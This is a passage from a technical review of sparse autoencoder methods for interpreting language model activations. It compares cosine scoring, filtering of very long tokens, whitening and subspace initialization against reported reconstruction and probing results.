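The gain was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 percentage points, and did not hold at deep layers of Pythia and Falcon. Pythia and Falcon use LayerNorm, which, like RMSNorm, gives the same output when an activation is multiplied by any positive number. Naihin and Stambler's suggestion that LayerNorm preserves some information about length therefore can't explain the result.

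### Do a few very long tokens explain the gain?

When Naihin and Stambler sorted tokens by length, the standard SAE matched the cosine versions on the shorter three quarters but failed on the longest quarter, where its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations and its variance explained was −183.5. The cosine versions also did much worse on that quarter, with variance explained of 0.25 and 0.33, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 on the others. A standard SAE from another research group scored −136, so the failure isn't specific to one training run.

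These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall score. A value of −183.5 means the squared error is 184.5 times the variance within the longest quarter. If the same SAE explains 77% of the variance across all tokens, the variance within that quarter can be at most 0.5% of the overall variance, which is implausible for the longest activations. The two figures probably come from different sets of tokens. Naihin and Stambler also give two values of variance explained, about 0.72 and at least 0.97, for what appears to be the same pair of SAEs, trained on 50 million tokens. This gap would arise if only one of the measurements included a few extremely long tokens.

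The failure also seems to involve far fewer than a quarter of tokens. Features that appeared only in the standard SAE were active on tokens with an average length of 9,689, 48 times the average for all tokens. At most about 2% of tokens can be that long, because otherwise the overall average would be higher. These long tokens are probably attention sinks.

The poor reconstructions can't lower probing accuracy directly, because a probe uses feature strengths, not the reconstruction. They could lower it indirectly if features for long tokens crowd out features for content, as Naihin and Stambler argue. They matched 8,661 features between the two dictionaries and found that the gap in probing accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0 when probes used only these features. They attribute the 87% of the gap that disappeared to features that the standard SAE never learned.

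Their own score-swapping experiment suggests a different explanation. They trained two SAEs on 50 million tokens and calculated each SAE's feature strengths with both scores, without changing any weights.

| SAE trained with | Probing with inner product | Probing with cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| Cosine score | 0.698 | 0.766 |

Probing accuracy depends almost entirely on the score used to calculate the strengths. The standard dictionary must therefore already contain directions that work about as well for probing, at least at this amount of training. The matching method could easily have missed them, because it required two features to have correlated strengths as well as similar directions, and a few enormous strengths on long tokens can greatly weaken a correlation. But swapping the score isn't a practical fix, because it lowered variance explained from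 0.71 to 0.60.

Tests with per-token selection also suggest that crowding isn't the main cause. With AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values for each token, the standard SAE reached an accuracy of 0.690 and the cosine version 0.827. This comparison is unfair on its own because 92% of the standard SAE's features were dead. But giving its encoder rows unit length revived them all, and accuracy was still only 0.668. In that version, an activation's length can barely affect which features are active, but it still multiplies their strengths. If the benchmark averages a feature's strength over a text, one token with a very long activation could outweigh all the others.

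So length does seem to cause the gain, but mostly through feature strengths. The most useful missing test is to train and probe a standard SAE without the extreme tokens. If it reached an accuracy of about 0.8, researchers could get the same benefit without a new kind of encoder. The absolute accuracies also warrant caution, because standard SAEs with nominally the same layer, dictionary size, sparsity and 50 million training tokens scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different experiments. The cosine version scored 7 to 12 points higher each time.

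One result does favor training with the cosine score. When Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 features most useful for predicting a concept, the effect on the model's output for that concept was similar with the standard and cosine SAEs. The unwanted effect on other outputs was 0.30 with the standard SAE and 0.017 with the cosine SAE.

### Changing the input, the score or the loss

Scaling every activation to unit length is a simpler way to remove length from the score, but it changes the loss as well. Let u = x/‖x‖ be the scaled activation and û its reconstruction. Multiplying û by the stored length gives x̂ = ‖x‖û, so

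‖u − û‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

For the same relative error, a token of length 3,000 therefore no longer counts more than one of length 30, whereas in the standard loss it counts 10,000 times as much. The table compares the possible changes, ignoring encoder biases.

| Design | How feature scores depend on length | Loss for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Proportional to ‖x‖ | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Cosine score | Proportional to ‖x‖ᵃ | ‖x − x̂‖² |
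| Reweighted loss | Proportional to ‖x‖ | ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² |
| Unit-length input | No dependence | ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² |

Changing only the loss barely improved probing accuracy. When Naihin and Stambler divided each token's error by that token's squared length, accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.536, compared with 0.648 for the cosine score.

Delisle and Tan tested unit-length inputs with ordinary TopK. They centered each activation, divided it by its length, and restored the length after reconstruction. Content FVU, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1, did not improve, going from 0.1365 to 0.1380 in GPT-2 and from 0.2214 to 0.2215 in Pythia-1.4B. They also tried subtracting the mean of each token's coordinates before scaling. This slightly lowered content FVU in Gemma-2-2B but raised it from 0.32 to 0.47 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's loss with the reconstructions also rose, from 2.50 to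 2.66.

Content FVU puts unit-length training at a disadvantage because it measures squared error in the original units, which gives long tokens more weight than they had in training. In the standard Qwen SAE, the longest 1.9% of tokens account for about a quarter of the error outside PC1. But the model's loss also increased, so the choice of metric doesn't explain all of the damage.

These results are compatible with the gains from the cosine score, which didn't improve reconstruction either. Delisle and Tan did not report probing results for their unit-length SAEs. The closest evidence is Naihin and Stambler's version with pure cosine scores, which rescales the reconstruction to the activation's original length. It reached top-1 accuracy of 0.783 in its single run, so most of the gain may not require a learned exponent.

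The learned exponent also causes practical problems. When each feature had a completely free exponent, 83% of the features at layer 27 died, so Naihin and Stambler had to tie the exponents to a shared base. On Mistral-7B, where activations at layer 8 have a length of only about 6, their usual starting scale killed every feature. None of these changes is worth the trouble for a researcher who mainly wants better reconstruction. A researcher who wants single features that identify concepts can start by comparing both scores on the same SAE, which takes little effort.

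### Leaving out the longest tokens

Excluding tokens can remove all spikes from the data, but only if the rule covers every token that has one. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance after leaving out the first position of each text, and again after also leaving out special tokens such as start markers. The table gives the share in percent for texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | First position left out | Special tokens also left out |
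|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start token added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Dropping the first position works in Llama only when the text begins with the start token. Without that token, other tokens in the text probably develop spikes too. In Gemma, the start token accounts for nearly all of PC1's dominance, but dropping the first position barely helps. This is probably because the software pads short texts at the front to make them equally long, so position zero holds filler and the start token comes later. Identifying the start token by its token ID avoids this mistake.

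A cutoff on token length catches spikes wherever they occur. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8% of tokens at layers 7 and 18. But at layer 30, the cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing, and PC1 kept 75% of the variance. Cutoffs were even less effective in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAE had a total FVU of 0.0135 and a content FVU of 0.278 on tokens below ten times the median, which implies that PC1 still held about 95% of the variance.

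In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward parts from their inputs. They discard a token if its activation at any layer is more than 20 times as long as the batch average, and almost all the discarded tokens are first tokens. Checking every layer catches tokens that exceed the cutoff at only some layers. But these spikes in length also raise the average. If one token in twenty has a spike, a spike of typical size can't exceed 20 times the average, so the rule would miss first tokens in a batch of 20-token texts. A cutoff based on the median doesn't have this problem.

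Filtering causes problems if the SAE is later used on tokens that were excluded from training. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without activations longer than ten times the median length, then tested them with and without those activations.

| Model | Content FVU on ordinary tokens, standard → filtered | Total FVU on all tokens, standard → filtered | Model's loss, standard → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
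| GPT-2 | 0.136 → 0.134 | 0.004 → 3.53 | 4.11 → 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.229 → 0.228 | 0.009 → 0.080 | 3.20 → 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.278 → 0.343 | 0.0004 → 0.315 | 2.50 → 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 → 0.195 | 0.044 → 6.44 | 3.04 → 3.77 |

On ordinary tokens, filtering improved reconstruction slightly in three models and made it worse in Qwen. When all tokens were included, the filtered SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma reconstructed activations much less accurately than returning the mean would. The features of a filtered SAE learned to reconstruct only ordinary tokens, but their scores grow with the length of the activation vector, so on a sink token they can add up to a very large vector in the wrong direction.

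### What released SAEs leave out

Several groups have published large collections of SAEs, and they treat long tokens differently. Delisle and Tan tested five of these collections on Wikipedia text. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that the usual FVU is half the error outside PC1.

| Collection | Treatment of activations | Content FVU divided by total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | Subtract each token's coordinate average, then scale to unit length | 1.03 (10.9 in original units) |
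| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2) | Leave out start, end and padding tokens | 1.04 to 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (tested on Gemma 3 1B) | Leave out start, end and padding tokens | 1.35 to 2.20 |
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B) | Leave out start, end and padding tokens; multiply all activations by one constant | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| Qwen Scope (tested on Qwen3-8B) | Leave out extremely long activations; cutoff not published | 4 to 220 on all tokens; 1.03 to 1.09 below ten times the median |

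In the OpenAI result, the ratio for the same SAE falls from 10.9 to 1.03 when the error is calculated on unit-length activations, because first tokens then have the same length as all the others. For Gemma Scope 2, the ratio is 2.1 even without special tokens, which implies that PC1 still holds about half of the variance.

Total FVU can make the newer collection, Gemma Scope 2, look better than it is. A middle-layer SAE from Gemma Scope 2 with about 61 active features has a total FVU of 0.124, while one from Gemma Scope with about 82 has 0.206. Both have roughly 16,000 features. Their content FVUs are 0.27 and 0.26, so the difference in total FVU comes from how much of each model's variance lies along PC1.

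Including tokens that a filtered SAE reconstructs badly can also improve its total FVU. At layer 18, one Qwen Scope SAE has a total FVU of 0.33 on ordinary tokens but 0.23 on all tokens. The extreme tokens add so much variance to the denominator that the ratio falls despite the large error on them. The failure is visible in content FVU, which rises from 0.34 to 20.8 when the extreme tokens are included.

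Text length has a similar effect if first tokens remain in the sample, because shorter texts contain proportionally more of them. Delisle and Tan evaluated one public SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. Its content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 with 128-token texts to 0.178 with 2,049-token texts, but its total FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119. Total FVU alone would therefore suggest that the SAE reconstructs long texts five times worse.

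Papers also use different denominators. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, calculate explained variance by dividing the squared error by the squared length of the activation, without subtracting the mean. The average squared length is the total variance plus ‖μ‖². If the error and the squared length are averaged over tokens before dividing, this gives

FVU = (1 − reported explained variance) × (1 + γ²)

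where γ is the offset ratio, ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. If γ were 1, an SAE with an FVU of 0.37 would have a reported explained variance of 81.5%, although it explains only 63% of the variance around the mean.

### Using a released SAE

A researcher using a released SAE has to prepare the activations as its developers did, with a start token if they used one and the same centering and scaling in the same order. With OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the user has to normalize each token's activation before encoding it and save its coordinate average and length to undo the normalization in the reconstruction. Llama Scope takes raw activations. During training, He and colleagues scaled the activations to an average length of 64, but they folded that constant into the released weights, so a user who scales again will give the SAE inputs of the wrong size.

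The effect of wrong scaling depends on how the SAE selects features. With TopK, mostly the same features stay active. After training, He and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold that a feature's score must pass. With a fixed threshold, doubling an activation's length can activate many more features, and halving it can turn most of them off.

The average number of active features is therefore a quick check for threshold-based SAEs. Delisle and Tan measured 81.5 for a Gemma Scope SAE labeled 82, and found similarly close matches for most others in the collection. A large discrepancy on ordinary text suggests wrong scaling or the wrong layer. With TopK SAEs, this average is nearly always k, so the researcher has to check the reconstruction error instead, using the developers' definition of FVU and their choice of tokens.

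When SAE reconstructions are put back into the running model, the safest choice is to keep the original activations for excluded tokens, because later layers depend on the attention sinks and the SAE wasn't trained to reconstruct them. Feature strengths on these tokens aren't meaningful, so averages over a text and lists of a feature's strongest examples should leave them out.

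## Sparse autoencoders: whitening

Scaling an activation to unit length multiplies all its coordinates by the same number, so it can't correct for some directions having thousands of times more variance than others. Whitening can correct for this because it rescales each principal component separately. Whitening was a standard first step in the older methods that SAEs descend from, but Sarawatula and Klindt note that most SAE researchers have overlooked it.

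### Why older methods whiten

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each data point is a mixture x = As, where s is a vector of independent sources and A is an unknown matrix. ICA tries to recover A from the data alone. If the sources have variance 1, the covariance of x is AAᵀ. Whitening makes the covariance the identity, so the new mixing matrix must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. With d sources, this reduces the number of unknown parameters from d² to d(d − 1)/2, which is why *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as solving half of the problem.

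White data stay white when rotated, so covariances can't identify the rotation ICA needs. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out that all the rotated versions have the same inner products, so cosines are the same in every version. ICA finds the rotation from other properties of the data, such as how often a source is close to zero.

*Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders* (Johnson and Corcoran, 2013) cites a proof that sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and ICA minimize the same family of loss functions, but only on approximately white data. It also cites experiments in which simple encoders worked best on whitened data, and evidence that the retina whitens small patches of an image before the visual cortex processes them.

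The ICA argument only partly applies to modern SAEs, which have many more features than coordinates. Whitening can make two sources in two dimensions perpendicular, but 3,072 features can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions.

### From activation to features and back

Researchers estimate μ and Σ = VΛVᵀ once, before training the SAE. Each activation then goes through four steps:

y = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ (x − μ)

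z = TopK(Wy + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

x̂ = VΛ^(1/2) ŷ + μ

The first step whitens the activation, the next two are an ordinary SAE, and the last converts the reconstruction back to the original units. A dictionary direction d in whitened space therefore becomes VΛ^(1/2)d in the original space.

This conversion changes the angles between directions. Suppose two independent features, each with variance 1, have the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. The two coordinates of the data are uncorrelated and have variances of 200 and 2, so whitening divides them by 14.1 and 1.41. The feature directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular. Conversely, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the original space but have a cosine of −0.98 after whitening.

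Whitening helps an SAE whose encoder starts as the transpose of its decoder. The activation (10, 1) contains only the first feature, but the two features' scores are 10.05 and 9.85 in the original space, compared with 1 and 0 in whitened space. The whitened SAE starts with better encoder weights, which an ordinary SAE can learn. In this case, those weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the decoder direction, as in the linear discriminant.

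Whitening can also change what counts as a good reconstruction. If eᵢ is the error along principal component i, the squared error in whitened space is

‖y − ŷ‖² = Σᵢ eᵢ²/λᵢ

In the example, whitening makes an error in the second coordinate count 100 times as much as an equally large error in the first. Reconstructing only the first coordinate makes the two features indistinguishable, yet it explains 99% of the original variance. It explains only half of the variance in whitened space.

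Studies differ on where they compute this error. Sarawatula and Klindt convert the reconstruction back to the original units before calculating the training loss, so errors keep their original weights and only the sparsity penalty uses whitened units. Delisle and Tan mention converting back only for evaluation, which suggests that they trained on the whitened error. Simon and colleagues attribute Sarawatula and Klindt's gains to weighting every direction equally in the loss, but that doesn't match the loss Sarawatula and Klindt describe.

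If the loss stays in the original units and the decoder columns can have any length, a TopK SAE can produce the same reconstructions with or without whitening, so whitening can affect only which solution training finds. If every column must have length 1, whitening also affects which features are in the top k, because their strengths are then measured relative to the spread of the data.

### The SAEBench results

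Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each. They varied the design, the dictionary size and the sparsity. They report 40 configurations, each trained with and without whitening. But the settings they list make only 20 combinations (12 ReLU and 8 TopK), so 40 is probably the total number of SAEs, counting both the whitened and unwhitened versions.

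The evaluation used SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of the tests measure whether deleting features has only the intended effect. Spurious correlation removal tests, for example, whether deleting the features for gender stops a profession classifier from relying on gender. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting the features for one class reduces the accuracy of that class's classifier but not the others. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

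| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction with reconstructions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Top-1 probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

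Whitening raised probing accuracy by about 7%, or 5.5 percentage points, in both ReLU and TopK SAEs. For ReLU SAEs, spurious correlation removal rose by 54% and targeted probe perturbation by 372%. Neither changed significantly for TopK SAEs. The 372% increase is so large because the starting score was only 0.021. Even with whitening, ReLU SAEs scored lower on both deletion tests than TopK SAEs did without it, so the large gains mostly narrowed the gap between the two designs.

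Whitening worsened reconstruction more than the roughly 5% drop in variance explained suggests. For TopK, the unexplained share rose from 0.163 to 0.206, an increase of about a quarter. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the SAE may use some of its capacity on directions that contain only noise. This would make more sense if they had computed the loss in whitened space. They computed it in original units, where using capacity on low-variance noise reduces the error very little.

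The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of whitening from that of centering. Whitening subtracts the mean, but the baseline's encoder doesn't, according to its equations, and Sarawatula and Klindt don't say whether they centered its activations another way. This probably matters little for Pythia, because Simon and colleagues found that centering hardly changed SAEs for other Pythia models, but they report no such test for Gemma-2-2B. A baseline with centering alone would separate the two effects, and one with standardization would show whether removing correlations adds anything.

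Spikes may also explain why whitening helps probing. In Delisle and Tan's sample, PC1 holds 87% of the variance at layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Whitening shrinks PC1 more than any other direction, so it reduces the influence of tokens with very large norms on feature strengths. Naihin and Stambler's cosine score reduces this influence too, and it also improved probing but not reconstruction. But Delisle and Tan's probes on 20 features gained almost nothing when they removed PC1. Those probes used different tasks and more features, so this is only weak evidence that whitening helps for some other reason.

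To explain why whitening should help, Sarawatula and Klindt simulated two sparse sources in two dimensions and tried about a million possible dictionaries. Without whitening, the dictionary that made the data look sparsest was not the true one, but with whitening, the sparsest dictionaries were close to it. The simulation illustrates the ICA argument well, but it has only as many sources as dimensions, and Sarawatula and Klindt leave analyzing real, high-dimensional activations to future work.

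### Whitening compared with removing PC1

Delisle and Tan compared whitening with their bypass method, which removes PC1 before training and adds it back afterward. They centered the activations for the standard SAE too, so centering can't explain the differences. The table lists results for standard SAEs, bypass and whitening, in that order. Bypass uses 63 features plus the PC1 coefficient, and the other two use 64.

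| Model | Content FVU | Total FVU with whitening, relative to standard | Model's loss with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 / 0.134 / 0.134 | 1.13 | 4.114 / 4.116 / 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 / 0.219 / 0.218 | 1.05 | 3.196 / 3.184 / 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 / 0.202 / 0.196 | 2.42 | 2.505 / 2.465 / 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 / 0.195 / 0.200 | 1.12 | 3.042 / 3.036 / 3.041 |

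In Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large, because about three quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1, compared with less than 0.3% for a standard SAE. The error along PC1 is only about 0.07% of PC1's very large variance, and the model's loss was as low as with bypass. On ordinary tokens, whitening also reduced the total error, by 16%.

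The other models gained little or nothing. Content FVU fell by less than 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B and rose by about 1% in Gemma-2-2B. Whitening raised the total error in all three, and each model's loss was higher than with bypass. For reconstruction, bypass is therefore the better choice in these models, and the two methods are nearly equal in Qwen.

In Qwen, the constant ε, which Delisle and Tan set to one ten-thousandth of λ₁, makes the divisor √(λᵢ + ε) nearly the same for most directions other than PC1. If Qwen's total variance is scaled to 100,000, PC1 has 99,888 of it, so ε is about 10. The other 3,583 directions share the remaining 112, so at most 112 of them can have a variance above 1. The rest have divisors between 3.16 and 3.32, while PC1's is 316. Whitening therefore mainly shrinks PC1 by a factor of about 100 relative to the other directions and leaves their variances almost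 as uneven as before.

In Gemma, PC1 is less dominant, and ε is slightly smaller than the average variance of the other directions. Whitening therefore equalizes the variance of those directions much more, and Gemma is the only one of the four models where content error rose. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results give no sign that equalizing the smaller directions helps reconstruction.

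A smaller ε would bring the result closer to true whitening, but it would also magnify noise and the effect of errors in Σ. Sarawatula and Klindt estimated Gemma's covariance from 32,768 activations with 2,304 coordinates each. Even if the activations were independent and the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances would range from about 0.54 to 1.60. Whitening would then stretch some directions about 1.7 times as much as others because of sampling error alone.

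### When a few directions hold all the variance

Whitening has a clearer advantage when activations vary mostly along very few directions. In the DNA model Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. At layer 14, 96% of an untrained SAE's features were dead, and centering reduced this only to 73%. About 58% were still dead after training. No feature's score was always negative after centering, so the dead features were dead because they never reached the top k.

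In the extreme case where centered activations vary only along v, each has the form av, and a feature with encoder weights w has the score a(w·v). The active features are always the k with the largest values of w·v when a is positive, and the k with the most negative values when a is negative. With k = 64, only 128 of 8,192 features are ever active, although every feature has a positive score on some inputs. If activations vary along a few more directions, more features can be active, but those that depend weakly on the dominant directions still rarely score among the top k.

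Simon and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective rank,

exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of variance along principal component j. It equals the number of dimensions if all have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. They calculate it after scaling all tokens to the same length, so a few long activations can't produce a low value through their length alone. The table gives the result for some of the lowest-ranking layers, with dead features measured before training.

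| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Dead, untreated | Dead, centered | Dead, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, 1 | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B, 1 | 1.22 | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, 1 | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, 1 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, 4 | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |

They recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This range includes every layer in their table where centering leaves many dead features, but also some where centering is enough. Counting dead features in an untrained, centered SAE takes one pass over the data and shows directly whether a layer needs whitening.

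Partial whitening is enough to revive the dead features. Simon and colleagues replaced each variance λ in Evo1 with λ^(1−α), where α = 0 leaves the data unchanged and α = 1 whitens them fully. No dead features remained once α reached about 0.6. At that setting, a direction that had 10,000 times the variance of another still has about 40 times as much, so partial whitening magnifies noise less than full whitening does. Standardization reduced the share of dead features only from 73% to 49%, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

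These results are for untrained SAEs. They show that whitening gives every feature a chance to be active, but not that the features it revives in Evo1 will learn anything meaningful. After full whitening, the 4,092 directions that originally held 1% of the variance now hold 99.9% of it.

### Starting features in the active directions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, propose changing the SAE's initial weights instead of the activations. They found that the outputs attention layers add to the residual stream had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Among the Llama Scope SAEs, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead features.

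Their method, active subspace initialization, projects each random decoder direction onto the leading principal components before training:

D ← V_a V_aᵀ D

The columns of V_a are the leading components, and the encoder starts as the transpose of the new decoder. If V_a has 768 columns in a space of 4,096 dimensions, about 19% of a random direction's squared length lies in the active subspace, and the projection removes the rest. The data and loss don't change, so features can still move out of the subspace during training.

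On attention outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the new initialization gave lower reconstruction error than standard TopK training or AuxK at every dictionary size from 16,000 to one million features. Cutting dead features from 87% to below 1% at one million features also required a different optimizer, SparseAdam, which updates a feature's weights and running averages only when the feature has a gradient. With the new initialization alone, the largest SAEs had more dead features than those trained with AuxK. Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank itself causes features to die, and they found little benefit where activations already use most of their dimensions.

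The low effective ranks in Evo1 are not directly comparable with these, because Wang and colleagues calculate shares from standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances. With one standard deviation of 10 and 99 of 1, the first method gives an effective rank of 88 and the second gives 20. Evo1 is still a much more extreme case. Simon and colleagues found that active subspace initialization prevented most dead features there only when they kept one or two components. With so few components, all 8,192 features start on a line or in a plane, which wastes most of a large dictionary. Whitening is the better-supported choice for layers with such extremely low rank, while active subspace initialization suits moderately low-rank activations and avoids magnifying noise.

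### A scale based on the model's output

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which treats all directions as equally important whether or not the model uses them. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that a network's behavior does little to determine this scale. Linear changes of coordinates altered cosines and nearest neighbors in an image classifier's activations without changing the function the network computed. The paper proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, but this choice is a convention based on the data.

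*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) bases its choice on the model's output instead. A vocabulary item's score is e·h, where e is its output embedding and h is the final activation. For any invertible matrix A, replacing e with Ae and h with A⁻ᵀh leaves every score the same, so training can't determine which directions are perpendicular.

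They add a requirement: concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman, should be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property causal. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

⟨e₁, e₂⟩ = e₁ᵀ C⁻¹ e₂

where C is the covariance of the output embeddings. The requirement still allows a whole family of inner products, and Park and colleagues choose this one for simplicity.

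For output embeddings, this amounts to whitening. Activations need the opposite treatment, which is multiplication by C^(1/2). *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses this transformation to find concept directions. Under it, a change v in the activation has the squared length

‖C^(1/2)v‖² = vᵀCv

which is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the resulting changes in score. A change that raises every score equally has length zero, as it should, because it doesn't affect the model's predictions. This scale therefore shrinks directions that hardly affect the output, even if ordinary whitening would magnify them. However, the argument applies only to the final activation. At earlier layers, a direction can matter through later computations without directly affecting the scores.

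There is some evidence that whitening matters for SAEs. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, trained a two-level SAE on 186,032 output embeddings from Gemma-2-2B. With whitening, the features for "Queen" included one for kings and one for women. Without whitening, they found no features with a coherent meaning. They judged this from examples rather than a score. They also whitened the embeddings with the embeddings' own covariance, which doesn't test whether C is a better scale for activations. Their main SAEs, trained on layer 20 of the same model, used unit-length activations without whitening. They didn't center these activations because they found that subtracting a mean made training less stable.

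Perpendicular concept directions are weaker evidence for the causal inner product than they seem. Later work used the causal inner product to study hierarchies such as "animal" and "mammal". In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this work's findings about perpendicular directions are trivially true in high dimensions, and they obtained similar results from random data. The same concern applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which found that differences between languages were largely separable under this inner product in three multilingual models. A comparison with random groups of words would show how much of that separation comes from the languages. For SAEs, the more useful experiment would be to train on final-layer activations multiplied by C^(1/2) and compare the features with those from ordinary whitening.
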